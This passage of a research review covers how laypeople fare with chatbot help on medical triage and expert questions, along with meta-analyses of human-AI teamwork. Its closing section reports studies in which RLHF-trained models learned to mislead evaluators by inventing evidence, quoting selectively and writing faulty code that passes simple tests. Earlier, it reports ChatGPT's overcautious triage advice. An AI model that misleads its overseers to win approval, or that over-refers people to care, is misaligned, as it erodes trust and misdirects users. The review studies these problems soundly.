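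Participants answered two questions about each scenario. In one, they chose which of five levels of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and the correct answer was the level all three doctors had agreed on. In the other, they named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four more doctors had separately listed plausible conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from their lists, even if it also included wrong ones.

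The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

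| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone (M) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with a chatbot (A) | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Controls, web search allowed (U) | about 47% | about 43% |

The 47% for the controls is an estimate, which assumes that the chatbot users averaged about 34%. Bean and colleagues report only that the controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. On these figures, the uplift was about −13 percentage points. The chatbot users were clearly worse than the controls on this question (p < .001 for each of the three models), although the paper's abstract describes them as no better.

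None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the controls in how often they chose the right level of care. Most people in every group chose the wrong level, more often too little care than too much.

In this study, the model received only what the participant chose to tell it, whereas it received the same text as the participant in the two-option surgery questions that Recchia and colleagues used. If participants had passed on the whole scenario with both questions and copied the replies, they would have named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. They scored about 60 points below that, a far larger shortfall than in any of the multiple-choice studies. On the level of care, which participants chose from a list, they scored only about 12 points below the models, but the models were much less accurate on that question, so participants had less accuracy to lose.

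### Where the correct answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions each model mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 points from the models' direct answers to their replies to users, and by at least another 34 points from those replies to the users' final answers.

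Incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, and in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One user with a gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion.

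Two people with the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other said it had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised going to the emergency room, since the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues treat this as a case of inconsistent advice for similar messages, but the first user had left out the sudden onset, which is important medical information. GPT-4o did not ask how the headache began, as a doctor probably would have.

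Missing symptoms may not explain all of the first loss. The researchers asked the models directly for all the relevant conditions, whereas a user might ask only whether to see a doctor. The models also made mistakes of their own. One gave too much weight to a passing reference to Saudi Arabia, and another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

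The second loss happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, when about half of users left it out of their final answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

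Some users did correct the model. In one conversation about a kidney stone, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Another user seems to have held back some symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later, which is a sensible way for a layperson to test a diagnosis.

Bean and colleagues do not explain why the controls named more relevant conditions. Perhaps it is because a web page about gallstones lists the typical symptoms, so a reader can compare them with the scenario. A chatbot user who forgets to mention where the pain is may never see that list.

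### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers often use medical exam questions to judge whether a model is ready for patients. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same ten conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. Chang and colleagues had found at least a moderate correlation in ChatBench, where the model and its users answered the same questions. The Oxford trial could easily have missed a weak relationship, because it covered only ten conditions, with as few as six exam questions for a condition.

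The researchers also replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o, which they told to act as patients with no medical knowledge and to use everyday language. These simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also unrealistically uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

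Simulated patients' results were not much better than exam scores for predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing the level of care, people using GPT-4o scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

Yet the simulated patients also scored 34 points below the models alone on naming conditions, although they could read the whole scenario and write fluently about it. So even users who aren't hurried or careless lose some accuracy, because they have the facts, the model has the medical knowledge, and the two have to exchange them in short messages.

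### When researchers write the question

If badly described symptoms were the only problem, people should do better when someone else describes the symptoms for them. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Germany that allows this comparison. Each of 600 laypeople read a description written by a real patient who was deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw advice on the case, and chose again. Half saw advice from ChatGPT and half from Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms. The researchers had entered the symptoms beforehand, giving ChatGPT the patient's full description.

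| Correct level of care | Ada, before and after | ChatGPT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 63.6% → 81.8% | 68.2% → 90.9% |
| Doctor's appointment | 82.8% → 83.4% | 83.8% → 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% → 36.9% | 16.3% → 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% → 64.5% | 54.8% → 54.2% |

Ada raised its users' accuracy by 11 points, while ChatGPT did not raise its users' accuracy, and the difference was significant (p < .001). Ada alone was right on 19 of the 27 cases (70%), about 6 points better than the people using it.

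ChatGPT's advice was too cautious. Of the people who saw it, 13% switched to a more urgent level of care and only 4% to a less urgent one. This may have helped in emergencies, but there were too few to tell. It also made people worse at recognizing when they could stay at home. The overall score counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency equally, although the unnecessary appointment is usually less dangerous.

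Participants in this trial tended to seek too much care, while those in the Oxford trial tended to seek too little. The mix of cases probably explains the difference, since several of the Oxford scenarios were emergencies. A cautious chatbot could therefore raise accuracy in one trial and lower it in another, even if its advice were equally good in both.

Kopka and colleagues also report how often people followed right and wrong advice, but some of these counts are impossible given the size of the groups, so they can't be used to determine whether people relied on the advice too much or too little. Interviews with 24 other people, who used the two systems themselves, are more informative. One had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Others decided to see a doctor quickly because the suggested diagnoses differed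 so much. Some liked that Ada stated how many people in 100 with such symptoms have each condition. The Oxford participants lacked this kind of guidance when they had to choose among a chatbot's suggestions.

### Chatbots that interview the user

Google researchers have tested chatbots that ask questions, as doctors do, rather than relying on patients to know what to mention. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to consult one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot about their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard topics of a medical interview, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse, and two chose their own questions.

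The researchers measured accuracy among participants who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other clinician, by checking whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. They included the reported diagnosis about 75% of the time, so the user-led version included it about 47% of the time if the 28% is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative. Whether the chatbot followed the standard topics or chose its own questions made no significant difference.

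This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information that users leave out. Because the participants had real symptoms, they could answer questions that no written scenario would have covered. But the experiment measured the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, accuracy fell more after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before, and a list of five suggestions could make choosing harder. This experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it does not show that people would have done better with a chatbot than with a search engine.

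Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions, so this comparison measures how well each interprets a transcript.

People seem willing to answer a chatbot's clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots in random order, without telling them which was which. One was the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other asked clarifying questions and showed its best answer so far in a separate column. Participants found the second more helpful and better tailored to their situation. The study did not measure accuracy, which people can misjudge. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o's users were more willing than the controls to recommend chatbots to friends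 and family for medical purposes, even though they had named fewer of the relevant conditions.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

OpenAI objects that the Oxford trial used a model it has since retired. The company says its current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times).

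The trial's senior author, Adam Mahdi, told Science News for *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models were already so accurate that their medical knowledge would be hard to improve much, and that "the problem was interaction with people". His point about accuracy holds for naming conditions, where the models alone could gain at most 5 points. Bean and colleagues write in the paper that it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between what the models can do alone and what people achieve with them.

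Choosing the level of care is different, because the models alone were right only 56% of the time. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, told the New York Times that models are trained mostly on textbooks and case reports, with little training on this kind of decision. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel's *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, similarly found that models scored between 58% and 76% on such decisions and unaided laypeople between 47% and 62%. A more capable model could therefore help people choose the level of care.

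A stronger model might also help people name conditions, by detecting when a description is incomplete or explaining which of its suggestions fits best. The SymptomAI experiment suggests that detecting incomplete descriptions may not require a stronger model, since all five versions used Gemini and differed mainly in their instructions. Andrew Bean, the Oxford trial's lead author, thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions instead of leaving users to write the perfect prompt.

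Critics also question the use of written scenarios. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may consult a chatbot differently about their own health. Trials like Oxford's may underestimate chatbots that ask good follow-up questions, because participants can only look for the answers in the text, while a sick person could describe the pain. But a sick person has no written summary of the relevant facts to work from. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users also unintentionally leave out important context.

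Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that researchers should not only use scenarios but also recruit people in advance and follow them when they fall ill at home. Such a study could settle much of the disagreement if it randomly assigned people to a chatbot that interviews them or to their usual sources, and scored the decisions they made themselves. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, already encourages patients to use these tools, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the Oxford trial, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that chatbots can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognize emergencies.

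## When assisted people beat the model, and when they fall below it

In most of the experiments described so far, people with a model's help scored below the model itself. Research on older AI systems found much the same. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

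These figures are Hedges' g values. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a gain of 6.4 points and a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points. Because g has no units, researchers can pool experiments that measured accuracy, errors or quality on different scales.

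Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was stronger, the combination fell below it (g = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

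Laypeople are usually less accurate than the model on expert questions, so the negative result is the relevant one for them. But few of the pooled tasks were expert questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also points out that most of the experiments predate frontier language models and often used simple classifiers. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of the result in any one of them.

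The same researchers have since updated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, which AI agents found, read and coded. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Crowd workers, who took part in many of the studies of expert questions, gained less from AI than other people did.

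### The condition for beating the model

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model answers a share M of the questions correctly. Let b be the rate at which people are right when the model is wrong, and d the rate at which they abandon its right answers and get the question wrong. Their accuracy is then

A = M(1 − d) + (1 − M)b,

which is the right answers they keep plus the wrong ones they correct. Subtracting M from both sides gives

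A − M = (1 − M)b − Md.

People therefore beat the model only if b/d is greater than M/(1 − M), the number of right answers the model gives for each wrong one. Both overreliance, which lowers b, and underreliance, which raises d, make this harder.

| Model-alone accuracy (M) | b/d must exceed | If b is 30%, d must stay below | Largest possible gain over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 10% | 25 points |
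| 90% | 9 | 3.3% | 10 points |
| 97% | about 32 | 0.9% | 3 points |

A more accurate model leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake. Someone who corrected every error of a model that is right 97% of the time would still score lower than the model if they also rejected more than 3.1% of its right answers.

In the experiment where people questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban, the counts given earlier put b at 37.5% and d at about 18%. The ratio b/d was therefore 2.1, but it had to exceed 3 for people to beat the model, which was right 75% of the time. If they had judged a 90% accurate model equally well, they would have ended 12 points below it, and with a 97% accurate model they would have ended 16 points below.

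In practice, people would probably trust a better model more, which would lower d. It would also lower b, unless they became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Selective deference avoids this problem because people who overrule the model only when they know the answer have a d of zero, so any b above zero is a gain over the model.

An answer can also count towards d even if the person never saw it. In the Oxford medical trial, d for naming a relevant condition was at least 64%, partly because the chatbot often never mentioned one to the user, in which case better judgment by the user would not have recovered the answer.

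The condition also implies that lowering d by one point improves accuracy as much as raising b by M/(1 − M) points. With a 90% accurate model, that is 9 points, so a warning that raised b by 8 points but also raised d by 1 point would slightly reduce accuracy. This may be why the biology novices who deferred more to the models scored better.

### Explanations

An explanation might help people see where the model went wrong, which would raise b, or persuade them to keep its right answers, which would lower d. Both rates can be calculated from *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise, for example, mentions the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". All participants read guidelines first, and the researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4's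 verdicts were right on 80% of them.

| | Novices: b | Novices: d | Novices: accuracy | Tutors: b | Tutors: d | Tutors: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46.4% | 22.3% | 71.4% | 48.4% | 25.1% | 69.6% |
| Verdict only | 24.5% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 34.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 20.3% | 11.5% | 74.8% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 72.6% |
| Verdict and highlighted text | 20.8% | 9.9% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 20.2% | 70.7% |
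| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 16.1% | 8.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 16.0% | 72.9% |

With an 80% accurate AI, b/d has to exceed 4 for people to be more accurate than the AI. It stayed between 1.6 and 2.1 in every row, so nobody came close. Seeing GPT-4's verdict nearly halved novices' accuracy on the examples it got wrong. Their overall accuracy still rose because they also made fewer mistakes on the examples it got right, which were four times as common.

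Written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, but had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants took 10 to 12 seconds on each example with reasons, compared with 6 or 7 with the verdict alone.

Chen and colleagues describe the novices as relying too much on the AI and the tutors as relying too little. The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the novices did, but also more of its right ones, and they scored 3.5 points lower overall. But the tutors weren't really experts at this task, since without AI they did no better than the novices. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition, so b is less certain than d.

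*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an older study, found a similar trade-off when the AI was no better than people. It used 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which requires logical reasoning but no legal knowledge. The AI got 65% of them right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. About 100 people took part in each condition. Those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got about a fifth more questions right than unaided people, and also did better than the AI.

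Adding expert-written explanations did not raise accuracy further. Explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when that answer was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure, much as Xu and colleagues later did with two suggestions from GPT-5-mini. People then agreed with the unsure AI less often but were no more accurate, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

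At 65% accuracy, b/d has to exceed only about 1.9, so this was a relatively easy test. In the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, explanations improved people's accuracy, but the AI alone would have done better. The 2026 meta-analysis also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. An explanation that only made people trust the AI more would produce these gains whenever the AI was more accurate than the people.

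Explanations may be more useful to people who find out afterwards whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked which experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had shown participants the correct answers. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48.

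Only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and no one had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. But the idea fits two of the successes, because Bansal's participants and those in the 2022 MMLU experiment learned the correct answer after each question. Patients, and novices working in a laboratory, often learn it late or not at all.

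### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, the fact-checking study mentioned earlier, lowered the other side of the inequality by reducing M. Its AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies, while individual people correctly judged 75.1%. To improve on the AI across the whole set, people would have needed a b/d above 7. The researchers therefore gave them only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of those, so b/d had to exceed only 1.5.

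The majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3% of these sentences. Using that vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. A similar rule barely helped in the study by Xu and colleagues because GPT-5-mini was often confident when it was wrong. The fact-checker's confidence, measured as the share of up to 50 separate attempts that reached the same verdict, was more informative.

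*Human-AI Complementarity* then compared nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Showing people web search results and quotations, without a verdict, reduced d from 28.7% to 20.7% and barely changed b, which went from 61.5% to 64.0%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict lowered d further, to about 14%, but also significantly lowered b, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate" did not significantly change either rate.

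Evidence alone was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). But with nine kinds tested, there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look this good by luck. Luck is less likely given the experiment with threatened animals, in which people found more errors with passages from the article than with an explanation.

In a larger follow-up, combining the AI's confident verdicts with the verdicts of people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set. Some of the rise from 89.3% may come from practice, since people who had done the task before could take part. In a later round, practised people without help raised the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer improved people's judgments, and the AI's full output, which included its verdict and confidence, made them worse (p = .004).

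All of this concerns claims that a layperson can check by reading a web page, which is often impossible with expert questions.

Combining separate judgments can also work in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made different errors. The people were medical professionals, however, so they had knowledge of their own to contribute.

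### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's, so that they notice when they disagree with it. In ChatBench this made little difference to the accuracy of people using GPT-4o. Committing to an answer can also make people defend it.

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead made the model slightly harder to consult. They gave 100 people from Prolific 60 MMLU questions on four subjects, with a button that revealed a model's answer. In any subject where they had outscored the model on a short quiz, some participants had to click a second button, which came with a reminder of both scores and a question about whether they really wanted to see the answer.

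In principle this encourages selective deference, since it steers people away from the model only where they seem to know more. Participants consulted the model less, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also consulted it less in biology, where nobody had outscored the model and nobody saw the second button. Collins and colleagues found that these participants tended to rate themselves higher and to rate the model lower in every subject. If distrust spreads to a subject where the model is stronger, d will rise.

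The quiz was also only a rough measure of who knew more, because it had just five questions per subject. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least four of the five right 19% of the time. Because participants gave only a final answer, the experiment can't show how often the model would have changed their minds.

### Learning which answers to trust

People can beat a stronger AI under favourable conditions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament played by teams of up to three people. For each question, a team first gave its own answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

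| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People's first answer (U) | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random (M) | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AI answers correct | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer (A) | 81.7% |

The teams did better than someone who could always pick the better of the two AI answers. To do that, they must have been right on at least 18% of the questions both systems got wrong. They also almost never replaced their own correct answer with an AI's wrong one.

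The 23 players were experienced at trivia, and the question writers looked for questions on which people and AI would fail in different places. That makes b unusually high. Laypeople answering questions about virology have much less knowledge to draw on when the model is wrong.

The teams also got better at choosing between the two systems. When the systems disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time early on and 75% later, after they had seen which systems tended to be right. When teams relied on confidence scores to choose, they were right only 52% of the time, probably because different people had built the systems and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more helpful.

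Agreement could also mislead the teams. When one system matched a team's wrong first answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Someone who asks several chatbots the same question could make the same mistake.

### Training on human approval

Besides how well people judge, b depends on how convincing the model's wrong answers are. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first to produce answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model can get higher ratings by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

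*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with ordinary training, without instructions to deceive. The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer two-option questions about QuALITY stories and argue for its choice. Then 35 people from Upwork, who could look at the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The participants did not know whether the model's answer came from before or after the training.

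The training hardly changed the model's accuracy, but people approved of its answers more often. The table shows how often they accepted its answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| What the model learned to satisfy | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments about QuALITY stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

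With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so b fell from 59% to 35% in the first case and from 53% to 30% in the second. People with a b of 59% would beat a 75% accurate model if d stayed below about 20%. With a b of 35%, d would have to stay below 12%.

Participants' comments suggest that the answers became more convincing because the trained model invented evidence or picked quotations selectively, and made its false arguments more consistent. A model trained to write programs learned to produce faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to run, and people accepted 18 percentage points more of its wrong programs than before training. Laypeople had caught GPT-3.5's mistakes in law and medicine mainly by noticing inconsistencies, so this kind of training may remove some of the best evidence they have.

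Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and people had little time to check answers, so the size of the effect may be different with current models or more time. The programming model was also trained on whether its code passed two simple tests, as a substitute for human ratings.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar divergence. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received evaluators' top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%, while vague wording, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths all became more common. These four measures describe the model's language, not how many people it misleads.
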